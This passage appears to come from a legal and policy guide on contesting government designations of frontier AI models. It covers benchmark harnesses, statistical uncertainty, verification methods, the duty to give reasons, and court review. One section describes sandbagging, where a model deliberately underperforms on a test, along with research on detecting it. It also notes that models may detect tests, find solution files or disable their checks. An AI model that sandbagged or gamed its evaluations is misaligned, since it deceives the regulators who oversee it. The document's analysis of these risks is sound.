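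Executive Order 14409 relies on voluntary cooperation, so before sharing anything, a developer should get a written assurance and ask which statute supports it. The developer should also avoid ordinary email. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft testing guide and warned that emails and their attachments could become public.

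### How the test setup changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that do not tell the player the rules. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A law with a threshold of 80 percent would have covered the model if regulators used the adapted setup, but not if they used the standard one.

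The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains a similar gap for the previous model, which scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness and 99.9 percent on the adapted one. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. This mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 96.7 percent on the adapted harness with reasoning effort set to none.

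OpenAI had already contested an official score on these grounds. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the standard harness, and the company reported 38.3 percent using two settings in its API. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer were acceptable, but a harness designed for the benchmark was not. He accepted different settings for different companies' models, provided the evaluator reported the settings and the cost.

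OpenAI wanted the harness that gave its model the higher score, but a developer disputing a designation will argue for the one that gives the lower score, to stay below the threshold. Chollet's rule also suits a competition better than a risk assessment, because an attacker can build custom software. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built such software for the public version of the games. Their harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from about 13 percent to 95 percent without changing the model.

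An official could cite that result as proof that a low score on a basic harness means little. The developer could answer that much of the ability came from the harness, and that the researchers reran the games on which the model did badly and kept the better score. Which argument is stronger depends on which attackers the law is meant to guard against. A foreign intelligence service can build a harness like this one, but a teenager probably can't. The agency should say which attacker it is considering and describe its harness in enough detail for the developer to judge whether such an attacker could build it. A general description of how a harness stores notes is rarely hazardous.

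### A score of 64 against a threshold of 60

Suppose an agency designates any model that can pass 60 percent of a certain kind of task, and a model passes 64 out of 100. The hundred tasks are only a sample of the ones the agency could have written, so a different hundred might have given a different score. The standard error, the usual measure of this uncertainty, is:

√(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 100) = 0.048

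The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 55 to 73 percent, and the threshold is well inside it. If the model had passed 640 of 1,000 tasks, the interval would run from about 61 to 67 percent, entirely above the threshold.

A model that passes only 58 percent of such tasks in the long run would still score at least 64 on about 13 percent of hundred-task tests, and the agency would wrongly designate it. On thousand-task tests, it would score at least 640 less than once in 10,000 attempts.

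The developer needs only two numbers, the tasks and the passes, to find this weakness. A few more facts could show that the result is even less certain, and none of them reveals a test item:

- **The number of task families.** Suppose the tasks are really 20 groups of five variants. A model that solves one variant will often solve the others. If the correlation within each group is 0.5, the hundred tasks contain about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 48 and 80 percent.
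- **The number of setups the testers tried.** If they tried five and reported the best, a model with a long-run rate of 58 percent would reach 64 at least once about half the time, assuming that the results were independent. Results on the same tasks would be correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 13 percent.
- **The grader's error rate.** Another AI model often marks the answers. If it wrongly passes one failed answer in ten, then 60 real successes and 40 failures produce a score of 64.

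An agency that follows current practice should have these facts on file. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators choose their setup on one group of tasks and report the score from a separate group they have not looked at. It also recommends that they compare an AI grader with human graders, keep full logs and record the settings they discarded. The guide is for outside evaluators and is not binding, but the United States and the EU are among the network's ten members, so their officials would find it awkward to defend a test that ignored it.

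#### A results table without the questions

The most useful document to request is probably a table with one row for each task, identified only by a number. It would give the task's family, whether the model passed on each try and how long it took. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) presents software that can calculate confidence intervals and compare models from such a table. He used such methods on a public ranking of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

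The table can also reveal cheating. The international guide warns that models may find solution files in the test environment, search for answers online or disable the checks they are supposed to pass. Hard tasks completed implausibly fast would be an obvious place to look. Finding hidden files may itself be a hacking skill, as an official might argue, but it is a different skill from the one the agency reported.

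A comparison between two models requires even less disclosure. In the earlier European example, Plover solved 60 tasks and a leading model solved 64. Suppose Plover alone solved 10 of the tasks and the other model alone solved 14. From those two counts, the developer can calculate that the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about 14 points in the other model's favor to about 6 in Plover's. The developer learns almost nothing from the counts about how its rival's model works.

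Although that result does not clear Plover, the Commission has to find that the models are equivalent, and a test too small to detect a difference between them is weak evidence that they are.

#### The official's reply

Uncertainty does not automatically favor the developer. With no other information, a score of 64 makes it roughly four times as likely that the model is above the threshold as below it, and its true rate is as likely to be 73 percent as 55. A law meant to prevent a catastrophe may not require officials to be 95 percent sure. The developer would do better to point out that testing more tasks would be cheap and quick than to argue that uncertainty alone should prevent a designation.

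The agency could also define the threshold by performance on its own fixed set of tasks. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes performance on the questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider range of similar questions. If only the fixed set counts, the choice of tasks no longer adds uncertainty, although results may still vary from run to run. But the agency would then have to explain why passing those particular tasks means a model is dangerous.

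Consistency also matters. Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability* tested 14 models in more than 500 runs and concluded that accuracy is necessary but insufficient. A model that reliably solves the same 64 tasks may present a different danger from one that solves each task about two times in three.

### When a low score may be misleading

Officials have more reason to fear the opposite error, in which a dangerous model looks safe. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, can cause this. A model may sandbag without being told to, or because someone trained it to.

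*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an experiment on whether investigators can detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. One team trained five models, some to sandbag and others to act as decoys, and a second team tried to identify the sandbaggers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes another experiment, in which researchers told a small model, Llama-3-8B, to underperform on multiple-choice questions. The model mostly picked answers by their position in the list, which left a visible pattern. The paper warns that a more sophisticated model could imitate a normal pattern, and calls methods for detecting sandbagging underdeveloped.

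An official can reasonably treat a score as a lower bound on what a model can do. This weakens a natural argument for the developer, that its own tests gave a lower result. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a model can detect these signs without its output mentioning them.

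An agency that alleges sandbagging should identify some evidence for it, such as a sudden jump in the score after light fine-tuning, and let the developer respond. Otherwise, the agency could treat a high score as proof of danger and a low score as proof of concealment, and no result could clear the model.

Technical faults can lower a score too. The company or agency running the model may have compressed it to save computing power, or formatted its instructions incorrectly. A developer will rarely complain about a score that is too low, but it may have to when the agency compares its model with a rival's. If the rival's model ran badly, the gap between the two will look smaller than it is.

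### Ways to check a finding

Figures alone can show that a test was too small, but finding a wrong answer key or a leaked solution usually requires inspecting the items or rerunning the test. Neither Executive Order 14409 nor the EU's implementing regulation gives developers a right to a retest, so a developer has to ask for one. The costs and delays in this table are rough estimates that assume some cooperation from the agency.

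| Method | What it reveals | Cost | Delay | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered disclosure | Settings and results to the developer's engineers, hazardous material only to a few outsiders | Officials' time for redaction | Days to weeks | Officials redact the detail that matters |
| Sample items | A few complete tasks and answers | Writing replacements | Days | The sample misses the fault |
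| Supervised rerun at the regulator's site | Whether the score repeats, and how it changes under other settings | Computing and staff time | Days to weeks | It repeats a faulty test accurately |
| Second test by an agreed independent evaluator | Whether a different test supports the finding | Fees and new test items | Weeks to months | The two tests disagree and nobody knows why |
| Cleared experts | An expert's opinion of the secret evidence | Fees, and clearances if needed | Days if already cleared, otherwise months | The expert cannot ask the developer's engineers what a log means |
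| Court-appointed expert | A technical report for the judge | Fees, usually for one or both parties | Months or longer | The model is out of date before the report arrives |

Tiered disclosure has a long history in export control, the field where developers currently have the fewest procedural protections. De Mooy points out in Tech Policy Press that the United States has for decades published the technical thresholds in its export rules, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

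#### Sample items

Samples are useful if the developer gets them at random. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks have a setup error, as in the Plover example. A random sample of five has a 68 percent chance of including at least one faulty task, and a sample of ten has a 90 percent chance. If only two tasks are faulty, even a sample of ten will probably miss both. These probabilities don't apply if officials pick the tasks, since they may naturally choose the clearest ones.

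The agency can retire the items it discloses and write new ones. Some retired biological or chemical items would still be too dangerous to hand over, so only an outside expert should see them.

#### Supervised reruns

A rerun is the best way to settle a dispute about elicitation. Without seeing the questions, the developer's engineers can ask officials to repeat the test with one try per task instead of ten, or with the safeguards on, and see how much the score changes. The cost of computing is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. ARC Prize's two best-known runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $26,000 and $19,000, very little compared with the sales a developer could lose.

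Rerunning the same 100 tasks does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 100, so in the 64-of-100 example, the developer should ask for new tasks of the same kind.

Officials may suspect that the developer will bring a specially prepared model. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. The two sides can reduce this risk with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. If officials recorded the hash at the first test, they can check that the developer has brought the same model. The two sides should also agree in advance what result would change the decision, because otherwise each can explain away a result it dislikes.

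#### Independent evaluators and experts

When the developer thinks the tasks measure the wrong thing, only a different test will help. Finding a neutral evaluator may be difficult. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. An official will therefore give little weight to a report that the developer commissioned alone. The two sides should choose the evaluator together and agree that both will see the result, whatever it is.

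NIST could be a candidate in the United States. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it has launched a program that tests models on data they have not seen. NIST would offer a second opinion on a label from the National Security Agency, though both belong to the executive branch. It would be a poor choice for reviewing a Commerce Department order because it is part of that department.

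Federal judges can appoint their own experts under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and the EU courts can also commission expert reports. An expert who answers to the judge avoids the suspicion of bias that either side's witness would face. However, American courts normally review an agency's decision on the record the agency had when it made the decision, so a judge may be unwilling to order new tests. The expert would also need a security clearance to read classified evidence, and the executive branch decides who gets one.

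#### Hiding the model and the test from each other

Sometimes the agency will not show anyone the test and the developer will not hand over the model. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company hosting the machine cannot read it. Trask and colleagues used one to run what they call a double-blind evaluation:

1. One side rents the machine and starts the software.
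2. The chip signs a hash of that software, and each side checks that it matches the code they agreed to run.
3. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its test, both encrypted.
4. The machine runs only code that both sides have approved.
5. The evaluator receives the overall results, and then the machine shuts down.

One pilot tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private questions from MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium. Google did not see the questions, and MLCommons did not see the model. The extra computing cost was under 5 percent. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. That trial used an old public model and public biology questions, so it put no real secrets at risk. Still, the evaluation took less than two hours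 once everything was in place.

The method relies on the chipmaker and the cloud company not colluding. In the Gemini pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud service, so MLCommons depended heavily on the chipmakers' honesty. Beers and Toner also expected the largest models to require significant engineering work. An agency with classified test items might refuse to put them on a commercial cloud.

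For a developer contesting a designation, the bigger problem is that an enclave also hides flaws in the test. If the answer key is wrong, the developer may learn only how many tasks its model passed or failed. Before the run, the developer should ask both sides to approve releasing the numbered results table as well as the total.

Few of these methods can be completed within a short deadline. A developer with ten working days to reply can realistically get the counts, the settings, a few sample items and perhaps a small rerun. It should request those immediately and ask the agency to commit to reviewing the designation when any slower test is finished. If officials refuse to release even a table of numbered results, the developer should ask them to explain in writing what harm releasing it would cause, because a court weighing the value of an additional safeguard will want to know how easy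 and safe the request was to grant.

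## Writing reasons that a developer and a court can check

An official who has tested a model properly can still lose in court if they explain the result badly. Both legal systems usually require written reasons so that the developer can decide whether to object and a judge can see how the official reached the decision.

### What American law requires

The most basic rule is section 555(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act (title 5), which normally requires an agency that denies a written request to give "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". The rule may not apply when an agency designates a model on its own initiative, because it has not denied a request. The developer can probably make the rule apply by asking the agency in writing not to designate the model, or to withdraw the designation. This will not work for export controls, which Congress has exempted from section 555.

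The statement can be brief, but it has to contain a reason. In *Tourus Records v. DEA* (2001), a company claimed it was too poor to post a bond, and the DEA wrote back only that the claim was "not adequately supported". The D.C. Circuit criticized that letter but ruled for the agency, because two internal memoranda written at the time contained its reasoning.

The *Chenery* principle, which helped DJI in August, comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the commission was considering plans to reorganize it. The commission found no dishonesty but would not let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, as other shareholders could. It said it was applying principles courts had already established, but the Supreme Court found that courts had established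 no such principle. In court, the commission also cited its long experience with reorganizations. That experience might have justified the order, but the commission had not relied on it when it made the decision.

Courts are more lenient with Congress than with agencies. Stack (2007) points out in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. A developer restricted by an agency can therefore hold the government to its original explanation, while one restricted directly by a statute usually can't.

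The U.S. Supreme Court said in the same case that agencies need not justify their decisions "with artistic refinement". A challenger who wins on this ground may still face the same result. The commission reconsidered, rewrote its reasons and reached the same conclusion, which the Court upheld in 1947.

The reasons must also support the decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court required a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Federal officials had ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seatbelts, then dropped the requirement in 1981. Most carmakers were planning to use belts that people could easily detach, so the officials doubted that the rule would do much good. The Court said this might justify rejecting detachable belts, but it faulted the officials for not considering a rule that required airbags.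 Similarly, if a model is dangerous only when it can run code, an agency that bans the whole model should explain why disabling code execution would not be enough.

### What EU law requires

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons they are based on. Article 41(2)(c) of the Charter makes giving reasons part of good administration. These rules cover decisions that the European Commission makes on its own initiative, including systemic-risk designations.

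The usual standard comes from *Commission v. Sytraval* (1998), a case about French state aid. The reasoning must be clear enough for the people affected to understand why the authority acted and for the EU courts to review the decision. The authority does not have to discuss every fact and legal argument, and the detail required depends on the context.

One sentence of reasons can be enough. *Council v. Bamba* (2012) concerned a newspaper publisher in Ivory Coast whose assets the EU had frozen. The EU's reasons identified her newspaper and accused her of inciting hatred and violence and of spreading disinformation about the 2010 presidential election. The Court of Justice thought this specific enough for her to answer, though whether the accusation was true was a separate question.

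A company that has submitted detailed arguments can expect more detailed reasons. In *Elf Aquitaine v. Commission* (2011), the Commission had fined Elf Aquitaine, an oil company, for a subsidiary's part in a cartel. Elf Aquitaine had argued at length that the subsidiary ran its own affairs, and the Commission replied with little more than assertions and denials. The Court annulled the fines. It expected a fuller explanation partly because the Commission had not held the parent company responsible in an earlier case. A developer that has sent the Commission a technical reply is in a similar position.

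The Commission must normally give the company its reasons with the decision, rather than wait until the company sues. This is stricter than the American approach in *Tourus Records*, where memoranda in the agency's own files were enough.

### The MetLife case

The closest American precedent for a capability designation concerns an insurance company. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators. The council can place a company that is not a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, if its financial distress could threaten US financial stability. Like an official assessing an AI model, the council has to predict severe harm that may never happen.

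MetLife received far more procedure than Anthropic did in June. The council's staff met with MetLife's representatives 12 times, and the company submitted more than 21,000 pages and had a hearing. In December 2014 the council voted 9–1 to designate MetLife and gave it an explanation of about 300 pages.

Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, rescinded the designation because the council had failed to explain or consider three things:

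- **How likely MetLife was to get into trouble.** In its 2012 guidance, the council had said it would assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. In MetLife's case it looked only at what would happen if distress occurred, and it denied that it had changed its approach.
- **How distress at MetLife would damage the economy.** The council wrote that holders of $30.6 billion in MetLife-backed securities "could sustain losses", but it never estimated the losses. It also refused to subtract $48.7 billion in collateral. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction".
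- **What the designation would cost.** MetLife argued that billions of dollars in regulatory costs could make it more likely to fail. The council said it did not have to consider costs.

An AI agency could easily make the second mistake by counting a model's users and the hospitals that run insecure software, then concluding that the model threatens hospitals. The agency would still have to explain how many more attackers could succeed with the model than without it.

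The council reasonably argued that requiring a probability of distress would set a "falsely precise" standard, and few people had predicted which companies would collapse in 2008. Officials could fairly say the same about a rare AI catastrophe. But Collyer found that the council had not given this as a reason for changing its guidance, because it insisted that the guidance had not changed. An agency that thinks such estimates are worthless should say so in its guidance before it designates anyone.

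#### What happened afterwards

Treasury Secretary Jack Lew strongly disagreed with the ruling, Lambert (2016) reported in *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*. The government appealed but settled the case under the Trump administration in January 2018, according to Wikipedia's *MetLife Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. MetLife stayed free of the designation.

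The D.C. Circuit therefore never decided whether Collyer was right, and other judges do not have to follow her. Her ruling on costs is the easiest part to distinguish, because it relied on the word "appropriate" in the financial statute, and a law on AI might require officials to consider only danger.

The council has since changed its standards several times. In 2019 it promised to weigh costs and benefits and to assess the likelihood of distress, and in 2023 it dropped both commitments. In March 2026 it proposed in the Federal Register to restore them. Under the proposal, the council would also designate a single company only if broader measures had failed to deal with the risk, and would identify steps the company could take to avoid designation. In July the U.S. Treasury reported that the council was still working on a final version. An agency may change its policy this often if it acknowledges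 each change and gives good reasons for it.

### A decision that would probably fail

Suppose Congress lets an agency limit the supply of any model that "substantially increases the ability of people without specialist training to disable essential services". A company called Larkfield sells a model called Curlew, and the agency sends it this decision:

> The agency has thoroughly evaluated Curlew and considered all relevant information. Curlew has advanced cyber capabilities that could pose a serious threat to critical infrastructure. No less restrictive measures are reasonably available. From today, Larkfield may supply Curlew only to customers whose identity it has verified. The agency is withholding further details for national security reasons.

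The main problem with the decision is that it gives Larkfield nothing specific to answer. Its short length matters less, since the Defense Department's memorandum on Anthropic was only four pages long and satisfied one of the two courts that considered it.

| Element | What the agency wrote | What Larkfield and a court need |
|---|---|---|
| Legal criterion | "Advanced cyber capabilities", which is not the test in the law | The words of the law, applied to this model |
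| Version tested | "Curlew" | A version number and the state of its safeguards |
| Method | "Thorough" | The task, the people or tools involved and the comparison |
| Result | "Could pose a serious threat" | Figures, their margin of error and why they meet the criterion |
| Developer's objections | Nothing | Each main objection and an answer |
| Milder measures | A stock phrase | The alternatives, why each falls short and what the restriction costs |
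| Withheld material | "Further details" | The kind of material, who may see it and the harm from disclosure |
| Ending the restriction | Nothing | A condition that Larkfield can meet and a deadline for the agency |

An American court might still uphold the decision if the agency's file contained a full explanation written when the decision was made. The redacted part of the *DJI* report may contain one. If the file contained only test logs, the government's lawyers could not use them to build an argument afterwards. In the EU, a decision like this should fail even if a secret file explained it fully, because Larkfield would not know the essence of the grounds.

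### A decision that would probably stand

The agency could impose the same restriction with a public decision and two secret annexes. The numbered paragraphs follow the rows of the table:

> **Decision on Curlew 2.4, March 8, 2027**
>
> 1. The law allows the agency to limit the supply of a model that substantially increases the ability of people without specialist training to disable essential services. The agency finds that Curlew 2.4 does this.
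> 2. The agency tested the version that Larkfield released on January 11, with its safeguards on.
> 3. The agency recruited 80 office IT workers with no training in hacking and randomly divided them into two groups of 40. One group used Curlew, and the other used the best rival models on sale. Each person had eight hours to shut down a replica of a town's water-control network.
> 4. In the Curlew group, 22 people succeeded, compared with 4 in the other group. The difference is 45 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 25 to 60. Many small utilities use the same equipment, so the agency considers even a 25-point increase substantial.
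> 5. Larkfield objected that the first replica had no intrusion alarm. The agency agreed, added one and repeated the exercise with new volunteers. Paragraph 4 gives only the second set of results. Larkfield also argued that real attackers could not practice on a replica, but the volunteers had no chance to practice either.
> 6. The agency considered relying on stronger safeguards. Larkfield updated them on February 9, but 9 of 20 new volunteers still succeeded. Daily usage limits would not help, because most successful attacks took fewer than 50 requests. Larkfield expects identity checks to cost it $12 million a month in lost sales. The agency accepts this estimate but considers the danger to water supplies more serious.
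> 7. Annex A contains the volunteers' sessions with Curlew, which include working attacks. Larkfield's security team may read it but may not share it. Annex B identifies the equipment and is classified because naming the equipment would show attackers which utilities to target. It supports only the statement about small utilities in paragraph 4. The agency completed both annexes before signing this decision.
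> 8. The restriction ends on September 8 unless the agency renews it with new reasons. If Larkfield changes the model, it may request another test, which the agency will finish within 20 working days. The agency will lift the restriction if that test shows an increase below 10 points.

Larkfield can now dispute the agency's reasoning. It might argue that a real utility has an operator who would notice the attack, or that 25 points is not "substantial". A court would probably leave the second question largely to the agency. The first could be a good objection, but Larkfield should raise it before the decision if it can. In MetLife's case, Collyer refused to consider arguments the company had not made to the council.

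The sentence about small utilities is the weakest because Larkfield can't check it without knowing what the equipment is. The agency could help by publishing a rough number of utilities or by letting an engineer with a security clearance read the page. At least Larkfield and the judge know which statement depends on classified evidence. If the judge finds Annex B unconvincing, the results of the exercise still stand, but the agency has a weaker reason for calling a 25-point increase substantial.

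The date of the annexes matters under *Chenery* because an annex that officials write after the developer sues looks like a lawyer's argument, however accurate it is. Officials should also separate classified material from confidential material, because a court might not keep the confidential material sealed. In the MetLife case, Collyer's opinion was sealed at first, and in 2017 the D.C. Circuit reversed her refusal to unseal other papers.

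### Whether detailed reasons help developers avoid the rules

Regulators can reasonably object that decisions like the second one take time to write and show developers how to stay just under the designation threshold.

Banking regulators have had a similar dispute over the Federal Reserve's annual stress test, which estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession and helps set how much capital they must hold. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and invite public comment on them. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said the program had suffered from "limited transparency" and had no meaningful appeals process (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

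Fed governor Michael Barr made the strongest case against disclosing the stress-test models in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He expected banks to move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, or to make their balance sheets look safer for the test. He also thought banks would object only to features that raised their capital requirements, so the test would gradually become easier. He argued that annual comments would make the test slow to adapt, and that the Fed could not take back a model's details after publishing them.

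Some evidence of delay already exists. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing capital buffers in place until 2027 so that it could consider public feedback. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) objected that this froze the buffers at outdated levels. The board nevertheless approved the stress test reforms 6–1 in September (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

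Barr's argument about delay applies less to a statement of reasons. The Fed asks the public to comment on its methods every year, whereas an agency explaining a designation writes to one developer about a test it has already finished. If the agency kept proper records, writing eight paragraphs should take only days. Answering technical objections takes longer, and in the Curlew example the agency had to repeat the whole exercise, though that was because the first test was flawed.

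The argument about gaming is more serious. Larkfield could train Curlew to refuse anything involving water networks but leave it just as good at attacking power stations. To counter this, the agency can reserve the right to use a different essential service in the next test. The Fed has done something similar for banks with large trading operations. According to a Chinese news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (Bao Yilong, 2026), these banks will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the Fed will use the one that causes the larger loss.

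Staying under a published threshold is also harder than it sounds when the agency uses new tasks for each test. Suppose the agency designates any model that passes at least 60 of 100 tasks, and a developer adjusts its model to pass 59 percent on average. Because scores vary randomly, the model would still have about a 46 percent chance of passing at least 60 tasks on a new test. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the developer would have to lower the average to about 51 percent. The rule has worked if the model really has become less capable, but the danger is that it does worse only on the kind of task the agency uses.

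Barr points out that officials cannot take back a disclosure. That is a good reason to keep test items and working attacks in an annex, since the agency can release more later, but it does not justify leaving the basic results out of the decision. In an emergency, the agency could issue a one-page decision based on what it knows that day, with a short expiry date. It could then write a full decision after hearing from the developer. A court would judge each decision on the reasons the agency had when it signed.

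## Taking a designation to court

Once a developer has the agency's reasons, it may have only about two months to sue, and it can lose the case by choosing the wrong court. It also has to decide whether to ask the judges to suspend the designation during the case. That request can matter more than the final judgment, because a full case often takes longer than a frontier model stays commercially current.

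### Choosing an American court

By default, a developer challenges a designation by suing in a federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act. It normally has six years to file. It can usually sue in the district where it has its headquarters, where the events happened or where the agency has its offices. The choice affects which precedents apply. For example, a developer that sues in San Francisco can rely on *Al Haramain* when it asks for a summary of classified evidence, but judges in Washington do not have to follow that case.

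Congress has replaced this route for some decisions. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 41*, a company that an agency excludes under section 4713 has 60 days from notification to petition the D.C. Circuit. Section 1327 rules out almost every other kind of review, including bid protests before the Government Accountability Office, which hears complaints about federal contracts. The review scheme expires on December 31, 2033. By contrast, the special statute that MetLife used gives a designated company 30 days to sue in a district court.

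Anthropic's sixty-day filing period ended on Sunday, May 3, 2026, so it had until Monday, May 4, to file. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) reports that the company sued in Washington and California well before then. Filing in both courts is sensible when an agency relies on two laws. Judges can transfer a case from the wrong court to the right one if they think justice requires it, but a developer should not count on that.

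A special statute can also create doubt about when to sue. In April, the D.C. Circuit told both sides to explain whether it had jurisdiction. The statute lets it review only "covered procurement actions," and the department might not have taken one yet. The court went on to decide the case. On June 24, three weeks after Hegseth refused to reconsider the exclusion, the D.C. Circuit joined a second petition to the first. A developer should consider filing a new petition whenever the agency issues a new decision, because the agency may otherwise argue that the case concerns a decision it has since replaced.

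While DJI's appeal was pending, the defense secretary published a new list with new reasons for including the company. The D.C. Circuit let the case continue, partly because the older listing might still be damaging DJI's reputation. But it left the government free to prove later that the case was moot, meaning that a ruling could no longer change anything. An agency that designates each new version of a model separately could also argue that challenges to earlier designations are moot.

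#### When Congress has not provided for review

Export controls fall outside the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), so a developer has to rely on claims that do not depend on it, and a constitutional claim is the safest. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee under a law that let its director do so whenever he considered it advisable. The Supreme Court would not review the dismissal under the APA, but it allowed the employee's constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly barred them.

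The other possibility is to argue that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. The Supreme Court severely restricted this claim in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), comparing it to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. The claim requires that the agency acted entirely outside its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute.

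Anthropic could have argued in June that using a hosted model is not an export. That argument would probably not meet this standard, because it concerns how far the Commerce Department's power extends, not something Congress expressly forbade. A vague argument is even less likely to succeed. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the company's *ultra vires* claim against the president's directive, partly because the company had mentioned four procurement laws only in passing.

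### How closely American judges look

Judges apply different standards to different parts of a designation. They review the agency's interpretation of the law most strictly. For forty years, the *Chevron* doctrine required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now interpret the statute themselves, although they may find the agency's view persuasive.

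*Loper Bright* still allows Congress to leave a judgment to an agency, for instance by using a word like "reasonable". If a law covered any model that "the secretary considers dangerous", a judge would have little to interpret. Developers who want the courts to protect them should therefore watch for such phrases while a bill is still in Congress.

A court that interprets the law independently may still rule against the developer. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that in September the majority read "manipulate" in section 4713 to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". In her dissent, Judge Henderson applied the same rules of interpretation and also considered the law's legislative history, but she read the word more narrowly. CCIA argues that the majority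 turned a defense against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers. That criticism is serious, but the majority reached its result without deferring to the department's reading.

Judges are more lenient about facts. In DJI's case, the D.C. Circuit asked whether the secretary had substantial evidence, meaning evidence a reasonable person might accept as adequate. The court called the threshold "not high", and a single news article met it. A log showing that a model passed 64 of 100 tasks would easily prove the score. Section 1327 also appears to let an agency support a finding with classified evidence alone.

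Under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, courts mainly review the agency's reasoning. Under *State Farm*, the airbag case, an agency fails if it relies on something Congress did not want it to consider or ignores an important part of the problem. It also fails if its explanation contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to attribute to a difference of opinion.

Courts defer most to agencies' predictions. When licensing power plants, nuclear regulators had assumed that permanently buried waste would release no radiation. The Supreme Court upheld this assumption in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), saying that judges must generally be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes scientific predictions at the frontiers of its field. Government lawyers used the same argument against Anthropic. Lin answered that even maximum deference could not justify upholding a prediction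 of sabotage for which the department had no articulable basis. In Washington, according to CCIA, the majority said that national security assessments call for "more deference".

The earlier example of Curlew, the model that office workers used to attack a replica water network, shows how the standards divide up a single case:

| Question | How closely a judge would look | A promising objection |
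|---|---|---|
| What does "substantially increases" mean? | The judge decides, unless Congress left it to the agency | The agency would count any measurable increase |
| Did 22 of 40 volunteers succeed? | Substantial evidence | The logs show that some of them had outside help |
| Would real attackers succeed too? | The most deference | The agency ignored the staff who would notice an attack |
| Would stronger safeguards be enough? | Arbitrary and capricious | The agency never tested the update |

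A developer has a better chance in court if it shows that the agency skipped a step in making its prediction than if it offers a rival prediction. A judge who cannot tell which prediction is right can still see, for example, that the agency failed to test an update it knew about.

Judges normally consider only the administrative record. Lin made an exception for a sworn statement by Anthropic's head of public-sector work, which she used as background because the record contained nothing about how Claude worked. The government argued that the company should have sent the statement to the department. Lin thought this made little sense, since Anthropic had not known the basis for the designation until after it sued. A developer that received notice would not have that excuse for failing to send its evidence to the department.

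### Asking for a stay

A lawsuit does not suspend a designation, so the developer has to ask for a stay. The federal appellate rules normally expect it to ask the agency first. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), judges then weigh four factors:

1. whether the developer has made a strong showing that it is likely to win
2. whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay
3. whether a stay would injure others, including the government
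4. where the public interest lies

When the government is the opponent, the last two factors merge. District judges consider very similar factors when a party asks for a preliminary injunction, such as the one Lin granted Anthropic in March.

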